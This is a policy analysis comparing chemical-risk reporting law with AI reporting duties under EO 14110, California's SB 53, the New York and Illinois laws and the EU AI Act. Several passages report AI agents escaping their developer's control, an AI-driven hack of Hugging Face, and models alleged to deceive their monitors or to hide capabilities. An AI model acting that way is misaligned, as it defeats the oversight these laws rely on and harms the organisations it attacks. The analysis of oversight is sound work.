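DuPont could also invoke a five-year time limit on civil penalties. EPA argued that each day DuPont failed to report was a new violation, but a judge might still have counted only the days within five years of the complaint, which would have cut the maximum penalty to $16.6 million. If DuPont had won on both points, the maximum would have been about $550,000, and under a stricter reading of the time limit EPA would have got nothing. Given those risks, the settlement looks reasonable. The time limit is harder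 to defend, because it favours a company that hides a finding for a long time. A law on AI findings could avoid this by starting the period when the agency learns of the violation.

The audit programme had also weakened Count 2. EPA had amended the programme's terms so often that it was unclear whether the agency had waived penalties for unreported contamination. The judge, Barbara Gunning, said she was having "great difficulty making sense of" the documents. EPA agreed to count only the years from 1992 to 1996.

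Nakayama told the board responsible for approving the settlement that companies had sent in significantly more information since the first complaint. He gave no figures, and some of the additional reports might have had little value. But companies do sometimes report as the law intends. Auer and colleagues recount that EPA learned of the dangers of PFOS, a related chemical, through substantial-risk reports in the late 1990s. Its US manufacturer then voluntarily stopped making it, and EPA restricted some 270 related chemicals.

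### Does a duty to report discourage testing?

The objection that a duty to report may deter testing also applies to section 8(e), because a company must report only information it has obtained. If DuPont had never tested its pregnant employees' blood, EPA would have had no basis for Count 1.

EPA has tried to narrow this gap through guidance. Companies do not have to search for information, but they are responsible for what a prudent person in their position could reasonably be expected to know, and deliberately avoiding information is no excuse. This standard would probably cover a manager who leaves a laboratory report unread, but it is harder to apply when nobody ran the experiment.

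The Act deals with testing separately, in section 4. According to *TSCA and the Future of Chemical Regulation* (Bergeson, Campbell and Rothenberg, 2000), EPA could at the time order a test only after finding that existing data were insufficient and that the chemical either posed an unreasonable risk or was produced in quantities that could lead to substantial exposure. EPA could therefore struggle to justify a test because it lacked the data that the test would provide. Companies had to notify EPA 90 days before making a new chemical and hand over any safety data they had, but they did not have to generate new data.

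Companies sent EPA more than 20,000 substantial-risk reports between 1977 and 2016, according to Auer and colleagues. But by 1994 EPA had issued final test rules for only about 120 of the roughly 70,000 chemicals in its inventory, according to Bergeson and colleagues. In 1997 the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, found that most high-volume chemicals lacked even basic screening tests on the public record. EPA and the industry's trade association confirmed this in their own studies, according to EDF's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects*. The industry then agreed to a voluntary testing programme, and EPA was to order tests of any chemicals that companies did not volunteer.

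The tests that companies did run helped EPA identify harmful chemicals. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported that EPA had evaluated industry data on 13 chemicals in its testing programme and judged three harmful. One of the three, used mainly to make nylon, affected an estimated 839,000 workers.

This does not prove that the duty to report caused the shortage of tests. The effects of most chemicals were already unknown when Congress passed the Act, and a company may skip a test because it costs money. DuPont kept sampling blood and water for years while subject to the duty. There is better evidence that penalties discouraged companies from looking through old files. Some companies complained of this before the 1991 audit. They had an interest in lower penalties, but EPA took the problem seriously enough to cap the fines.

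Bergeson and colleagues, who represented industry clients, argued instead that compulsory disclosure had lessened the need for compulsory testing. This is hard to reconcile with what EDF had found three years earlier, because disclosure can only spread data that already exist. A law that relies on companies' findings needs a separate duty to test, whether or not reporting discourages testing.

EPA partly made up for the missing tests by learning to predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure. Congress also changed the rules for new chemicals in 2016. EPA used to drop about 80% of them from review and let them go to market, but it now has to make a finding on the risk of every one, according to its statistics on the programme.

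### What carries over to AI models

The trigger in section 8(e) would suit AI findings well. Under a rule like EPA's, OpenAI would probably have had to report its first test results on Astra, even though it had reached no firm conclusion and had not released the model.

EPA's 30-day deadline, however, would be too slow for AI. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing its concerns, so a company on the same schedule could meet the deadline and still report after the release. A month's delay matters less for a chemical such as PFOA, which does its harm over years.

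Another difference is that toxicologists have established ways of measuring an increase in tumours, so EPA can tell companies to report a significant one. AI evaluation is less settled, as the Singapore Consensus acknowledges, and legislators would struggle to write an equally precise list of reportable results. But toxicology results can be disputed too. Toxicologists failed to reproduce the eye defect that 3M had reported, and DuPont and EPA disagreed about what the cord blood showed. EPA required the report first and argued about its meaning afterwards. This could also work for disputed AI tests if the agency receiving the reports had the staff to deal with false alarms.

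Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. Auer and colleagues note that health and safety studies of chemicals have less protection from disclosure than other company information, although DuPont was still able to keep secret which chemicals it had tested on rats in 1997. An agency can usually publish that a chemical causes tumours without helping anyone do harm. It often could not safely publish findings about dangerous AI capabilities, so outsiders would be less likely to notice what a company had left out of its reports.

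## The 2023 US order that made AI developers report test results

AI developers in the United States had a federal reporting duty for less than fifteen months. President Biden created it in Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. During that time, the Commerce Department sent developers a compulsory survey and proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but the rule never took effect. The order covered developers as soon as they planned a large enough model, whereas the chemical law requires a company to report only once it has information about a danger.

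### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses and judged them adequate.

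Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report it. Such a cluster could in theory complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

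Companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights (its parameters, which a thief could use to run a copy), and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and explain what they had done to make the model safer. Until NIST, the government's standards agency, issued guidance on testing, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. These categories would have covered OpenAI's 2026 tests of Astra.

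The order did not make clear whether companies had to run such tests. Thomas Woodside, writing for CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that it might only require companies to report the results of tests they chose to run. He still thought the reporting requirement was useful, because the government should know if a developer was not testing.

### The power to survey industry

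The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President take steps to ensure that private industry can supply the national defence. During the COVID-19 pandemic, President Trump used the Act to control exports of medical goods and increase production of critical supplies, according to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023). Section 705 of the Act, now section 4555 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, lets the President require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony as necessary to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress specified that the President can use this power to study whether US industry can support the national defence.

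Commerce conducts these studies through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whose *Industrial Base Surveys* sets out the procedure. BIS must first define the survey's scope and purpose and check that it cannot get the data from another authoritative source. It then writes to the companies it has selected. They must answer fully by the deadline, even if they have signed confidentiality agreements with customers. A company official certifies that the answers are complete and correct.

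If a company does not answer, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the government can ask a federal court to enforce it. The court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Wilfully failing to answer is also a crime under section 705, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. EPA could seek more than three times that fine for each day DuPont failed to report. For a large AI developer, the court order and the threat of prison would matter far more than the fine.

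BIS treats every answer as confidential. It may not disclose an answer unless a senior official decides that withholding it would be against the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same criminal penalty as a company that wilfully refuses to answer.

### Could the Act support a standing duty?

BIS normally sends questions to companies it has chosen, but the order called for information "on an ongoing basis", and Commerce later proposed that companies should report without being asked. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a conservative advocacy group, called this an abuse of emergency powers. It argued that AI was not an emergency and that the reporting would go on indefinitely.

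The argument about emergencies is weak, because section 705 does not require the President to declare one before asking for information. It also lets him require reports "by regulation", which seems to allow recurring ones. The objection to indefinite reporting is stronger, because he can use the power only after a competent authority has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and that condition suits a single study better than a duty with no end date.

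Commerce also had to connect the reports with defence supply. In its notice of the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), it argued that manufacturers would build AI models into military equipment, so the government needed to know whether the models were available, reliable and secure. It added that foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use the models to develop weapons, and that the government might have to invest in countermeasures. Only the second argument clearly covers a finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it is only loosely connected with industrial supply.

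The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, concluded from the public comments that a court challenge was unlikely. The main trade associations complained more about the frequency and cost of reports than about Commerce's power to demand them. The rule never took effect, so no court had to decide whether the Act supported it.

### The rule Commerce proposed

BIS published its proposal on 11 September 2024. Under it, companies would have to notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations and any large new computing cluster, including those planned for the following six months. BIS would then send them questions on the subjects listed in the order. It could also ask for "other information" about a model's safety or risks to national security. BIS attributed this extra topic to section 4.2 of the order, but the order does not contain it.

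| Step | Deadline for the company |
|---|---|
| Notify BIS of training runs and clusters | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answer BIS's questions | 30 calendar days |
| Correct an incomplete notice or answer | 14 calendar days |
| Answer follow-up questions | 7 calendar days |

After a notification, a company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

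This timetable would have worked badly for a sudden finding. The quarterly notice covered only the training run or cluster, and BIS would receive test results later, when the company answered its questions. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra on 7 August 2026, so its next notice would have been due on 15 October. Even if BIS had sent questions that day, OpenAI could have waited until 14 November to answer them, 72 days after it released the model. BIS could have found out sooner if it had already been asking about Astra following an earlier notice, but the rule did not require the company to report a new result between notices unless BIS asked.

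The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, proposed in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) that companies report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovering them. It also asked for raw test data, because averages can hide the most worrying results. In its example, 100 biologists test a model that improves their ability to obtain a biological weapon by 10% on average, but ten of them gain 20%.

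The institute also wanted to know the testers' expertise and any conflicts of interest, and it proposed a confidential channel for company staff. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from IAPS, an AI policy think tank, recommended a similar channel for staff and outsiders. Either channel could have helped BIS discover findings that a company had left out.

Trade associations wanted fewer reports. BIS had estimated that answering its questions would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, or about 333 hours each if 15 companies had to report. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) called this a vast underestimate and asked for reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports, because preparing them would involve engineers, testers, lawyers and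 the staff who forecast demand for computing. These complaints are reasonable for plans to build data centres, which take a long time to carry out, but less convincing for test results, because a company that has just found a dangerous capability does not need 60 days to report it.

Both associations also asked for an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, under which the public can request government records. BIS proposed to receive the notices by email, but CCIA wanted a more secure method for such sensitive material.

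### What companies reported

Commerce issued its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said that month that it required companies to share their safety data "every time they train a new large language model", according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants*. On 29 January, the White House announced that the government had compelled developers to report vital information, especially safety test results (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order*, 2024).

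Test results may not have been arriving as regularly as these statements suggest. According to Commerce's September notice, BIS had collected information through the survey, and companies that had completed it would have to report any changes once the rule took effect. Some companies had therefore answered, but perhaps only once.

The notice does not disclose how many companies answered or what they reported, and the White House announcement does not mention any dangerous capability that a company had reported. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and it acknowledged that the 10^26 figure was above "all or virtually all models in use". The survey may therefore have produced more information about plans than about the capabilities of finished models.

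### No route to Congress

Section 4.2 did not require Commerce to tell Congress what companies had reported, and the proposed rule did not add such a requirement. A committee could ask for the information, but section 705's ban on disclosure contains no exception for Congress, so an official who did not want to share it could cite the ban as a reason to refuse.

The Act once had an exception of this kind, which let Congress and its committees see certain confidential information gathered by the Office of Price Stabilization, the agency that controlled prices during the Korean War. Congress deleted the clause in 1992. Because the clause applied only to that agency's old records, its deletion is weak evidence about whether Congress meant to give up access to later surveys.

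President Biden sent Congress a message about another part of section 4.2, which imposed record-keeping and reporting requirements for foreign customers of US cloud-computing companies. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, that part rested on a declared national emergency over cyberattacks. The message informed Congress of the new requirements but did not report anything developers had found in their models.

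### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148, and a note in the U.S. Code places the revocation in section 2(ggg). The administration later wrote, in a plan reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI relies on voluntary cooperation.

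Commerce never adopted the proposed rule. It would have become section 702.7 of the department's regulations, which still end at section 702.6 in the eCFR, the government's online edition. Adopting the rule would have given the reporting duty some protection, because Commerce would probably have had to issue another rule to remove it. But a new administration could have done that without a vote in Congress.

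Woodside warned in 2024 that a future president could rescind the order, and he urged Congress to put the duty into law. He also wanted Congress to create an office to analyse the reports, and to consider giving the government power to halt a dangerous model. Congress did not pass such a law before the order was revoked, although bills introduced in 2026 would create a statutory duty. The chemical industry's duty to report has lasted since 1976 because it is in a statute, which a president cannot revoke.

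The Commerce Department kept its power to survey industry after the order ended. According to a 2025 notice in the Federal Register, its surveys under section 705 are mandatory and take place "on occasion". Commerce could use one to ask AI developers about dangerous capabilities, but developers have no duty to report under that power until the department asks.

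## California's frontier AI law and the New York and Illinois laws that followed

California created a reporting duty in state law eight months after President Trump revoked the federal one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. All three require developers to report serious incidents to a state agency. California does not treat a dangerous test result as an incident, so the state learns about dangerous capabilities mainly from periodic risk summaries and from what companies publish when they release a model.

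SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. Newsom had vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, and then convened the working group behind the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none, but late amendments weakened it. They narrowed reportable incidents largely to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the summaries of risk from internal use confidential.

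### Who must report, and what counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can pass the threshold by continuing to train an older model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only the large ones must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their risk assessments.

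The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definition therefore seems to exclude a cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model step by step, though it does cover expert-level help given to a criminal with a biological weapon.

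A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

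Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. The theft of a model's weights does not have to be reported unless it leads to death or injury. The definition in the part of the law that protects employees also covers thefts of weights that lead to property damage, but the reporting duty does not.

These limits excluded the best-known AI incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state did not consider the attack to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI's finding about Astra would not have met it either. The legislature wrote in its findings that timely reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", but it did not require a report when a capability emerges.

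OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. Newsom later signed two bills intended to strengthen safeguards on AI systems, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

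### Deadlines and risk summaries

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report if it learns more.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That may be the police or another public safety agency, so Cal OES might learn of an emergency after another agency does.

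Because the 15 days start at discovery, a company that monitors its models badly may report an incident late and still meet the deadline. The California Attorney General's Office says in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days afterwards. The monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed would deal with part of this problem.

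Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Companies often use a new model internally before they release it, and a model that evaded monitoring could do damage that outsiders would not see. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and gives to Cal OES in writing. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to approve the schedule.

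Such a summary can include a dangerous-capability finding but does not have to. The Astra result would belong in it if the company had assessed what the model might do unsupervised on OpenAI's own systems, but could be missing if OpenAI saw the danger only in what customers might do with the model.

The law also requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, by the time they release a new model. They can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the full version for five years. OpenAI had to publish the summary for Astra by 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. If OpenAI had sent Cal OES a quarterly summary just before its August finding, the next one would have been due in early November, about two months after the public could read about the model.

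### What the legislature would learn

Developers and members of the public file reports through a confidential online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-use summaries. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act because the legislature decided that disclosure might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

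Cal OES and the attorney general may, but need not, pass incident reports and reports from employees to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The clause that lets them forward reports does not mention the internal-use summaries.

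| Document | What reaches the legislature |
|---|---|
| Incident report | The report itself, if Cal OES or the attorney general chooses to send it; otherwise only anonymised information in an annual report |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Nothing that SB 53 provides for |
| Risk assessment at a model's release | The version the developer publishes, with any details removed |

Legislators are therefore least likely to see the document in which a developer might disclose a dangerous capability before release. SB 53 gives legislative committees no right to a copy. A committee could try to subpoena it, but would have to know what to ask for.

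Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. A legislator might learn, for example, that developers reported three incidents and roughly what kind they were, but not which companies to question. So few companies train models of this size that Cal OES may have to leave out basic details to keep the companies anonymous.

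Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for Newsom, told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. The law requires the Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. But the department does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the Hugging Face attack. It also stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, before the attack.

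### Penalties and false statements

Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large developer that fails to report an incident, fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement the law bans, or does not follow its own safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

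For a company barely large enough to face a penalty, $1 million is 0.2% of its annual revenue. In the early 1990s, EPA could seek $25,000 a day from chemical companies, so the penalty for not reporting could have reached $1 million after 40 days. SB 53 does not specify whether each day counts as a new violation. If days are not counted separately, a developer that hid an incident for years would risk no larger a penalty than one that reported it a month late.

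A company that reports on time can still break the law by giving a misleading account. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither rule applies to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

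### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards described in the company's own framework. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The framework called for extra safeguards on such models to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of the law.

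OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It argued that its framework required the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy, but said it had clarified the wording in the safety report released with the model.

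The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

OpenAI's position would have been stronger if it had changed the framework before the release, which SB 53 allows as long as the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law's good-faith exception covers false statements but not a failure to follow the framework. Still, a court would have to decide what an ambiguous sentence meant and whether the indirect tests were good enough. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that SB 53 sets a low floor, since a company picks its own safety plan and must then follow it and be honest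 about it. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by writing a vaguer plan.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, while SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, remedies that SB 53's penalty clause doesn't offer.

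The dispute is partly over how much OpenAI has told the state. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI had told the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but, according to the complaint, refused to give full details. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had engaged constructively with the office and published detailed technical reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report a loss of control only if it caused death or injury or met another part of the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models try to deceive their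 monitors, which might bring some of the incidents under the definition's deception clause.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law and aligned some of the main definitions. Like California, New York now uses a $500 million revenue threshold to identify large developers, according to the National Law Review.

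Developers in New York will report to the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's banking and insurance regulator, where a new office will administer the act. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that in the version Hochul approved in December, the 72 hours ran from the developer's "determination" that an incident had happened. A limit of that kind is less strict than it looks, because a company can notice strange behaviour weeks before it decides that the behaviour counts as an incident.

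Large developers must also file a statement with DFS identifying themselves before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and pay a share of the cost of oversight. These filings give DFS a register that at least shows which companies should be reporting to it, whereas SB 53 does not create one.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It largely follows the California and New York laws but adds a yearly independent audit for large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The deadlines and recipients in the table come from Tech Jack Solutions, and the penalty comes from Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. Both sources described the bill before Pritzker signed it.

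| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of physical harm |
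| Recipient | Cal OES; in an emergency, an appropriate authority | DFS | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general |
| Route to the legislature | Cal OES or the attorney general may forward reports; anonymised annual report from 2027 | Indirect: developers report to DFS, not to legislators | Indirect: developers report to the agency and attorney general, not to legislators |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation; only the attorney general can sue | Civil fines, lower than first proposed; DFS and the attorney general share enforcement | Up to $3 million per incident; only the attorney general can enforce |

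### What an independent audit adds

Under a self-reporting law, the company decides whether an event meets the definition of an incident. If it decides against reporting, the agency may never learn about the event. From 2028, large developers in Illinois will have to hire an independent third party each year to check whether they comply with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An auditor with access to internal records could look for incidents the company chose not to report and check whether it ran the tests it promised. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, an auditor could have examined the indirect tests of autonomy that outsiders had to take on trust.

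EPA's experience in the 1990s suggests that such checks would find unreported information. Once EPA capped the fines for unreported studies that chemical companies found in their own files, the companies handed over a large number of them. An independent auditor would depend less on the company's willingness to look.

However, an audit that measures a company against its own framework is easy to pass if the framework is vague. A yearly audit would also often come too late for a finding like the one on Astra.

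The industry's main complaint is that qualified auditors do not exist yet. The Computer & Communications Industry Association argues that there is no standard method, no recognised profession and no agreement on what counts as evidence, according to Tech Jack Solutions. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 delayed annual audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law requires no audits. New York also dropped audits from its act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois has allowed about 18 months before its audit requirement begins. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors a year before then, so some of the missing expertise may develop in time.

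### The compelled-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court applied a fairly lenient test to state rules requiring "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in advertising. Opponents of AI reporting laws can argue that a catastrophic risk assessment is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, because it is a prediction about a subject on which experts disagree. A company that has to publish one must express an opinion it might have preferred to keep to itself.

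Two rulings by the federal appeals court that covers California lend this argument some support. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court upheld an order blocking a state requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it sided with a social media company that objected to telling the attorney general how it defined and moderated hate speech and disinformation. Both laws required companies to report to the state, not only to the public.

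But both cases concerned companies' views on what other people may lawfully say or read. A report that someone stole a model's weights and a person died as a result is much closer to an ordinary accident report. Since 1976, chemical companies have had to tell the EPA about substantial risks, often before the science was settled. SB 53 also lets each developer set its own risk thresholds and reach its own conclusions.

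The objection is therefore weak against incident reports, although a developer must give its reasons for considering the event a critical safety incident, which is partly a matter of opinion. It is stronger against the risk assessments that large developers must publish. If a court struck down the requirement to publish them, the incident reporting requirement could survive, because SB 53 says the rest of the law remains in force if one part is invalid.

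The closest challenge so far seems to be a December 2025 lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI over another California law, which requires AI companies to disclose what data they train on. xAI called that law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That complaint would be harder to make against SB 53, which lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish and keeps their reports to Cal OES out of public records.

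### Federal preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. In December 2025, days before Hochul approved the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI regulation. An executive order normally cannot cancel a state statute by itself, because the power to preempt comes from Congress. The FRONTIER Act, one of the federal bills introduced in 2026, contains a preemption clause. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

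Supporters of preemption object to making developers follow a patchwork of state rules for the same model. Levi and colleagues see such a patchwork emerging, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws substantially harmonised and argues that together they amount to a national standard. The differences in reporting rules look manageable. A developer that met the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois could send California the same information well within 15 days, although it would still have to deal with several agencies and definitions.

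The bigger danger is that Congress might remove the state reporting duties without replacing them. California Attorney General Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to block state AI rules, but he also joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large AI developers, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). These positions are compatible because a federal reporting duty could coexist with the state ones.

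SB 53 lets developers avoid duplicate reports. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated federal standard, California will treat it as complying with the state's incident reporting rules. A developer that then breaks the federal standard also breaks California law. A voluntary federal guideline could therefore become binding on a company that chose to follow it. New York's DFS will also be able to approve federal standards as an alternative for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk.

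This procedure would spare companies some paperwork, but it could leave state legislators less informed. The federal standard need not require developers to report to California. Cal OES's annual report covers only incidents the office has reviewed, so an incident that a developer reported only to a federal agency might never appear in it.

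## The European Union: reports to the AI Office

An AI developer that follows the European Union's Code of Practice must send the AI Office the results of its dangerous-capability tests by the time it releases a model, even if nothing has gone wrong. California requires only a published summary at that point. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand further information, test models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The law does not require the Commission to share companies' reports with the European Parliament.

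### Which models the AI Act covers

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the law, defines systemic risks as those that come from a model's most powerful capabilities and could harm public health, safety, security or fundamental rights on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's law and in the revoked US order.

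The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Companies plan their computing needs in advance, so the Commission may hear of a model before its training has finished. But computing power alone triggers the notice, so the company does not have to report what the model can do.

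A company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

### The model report

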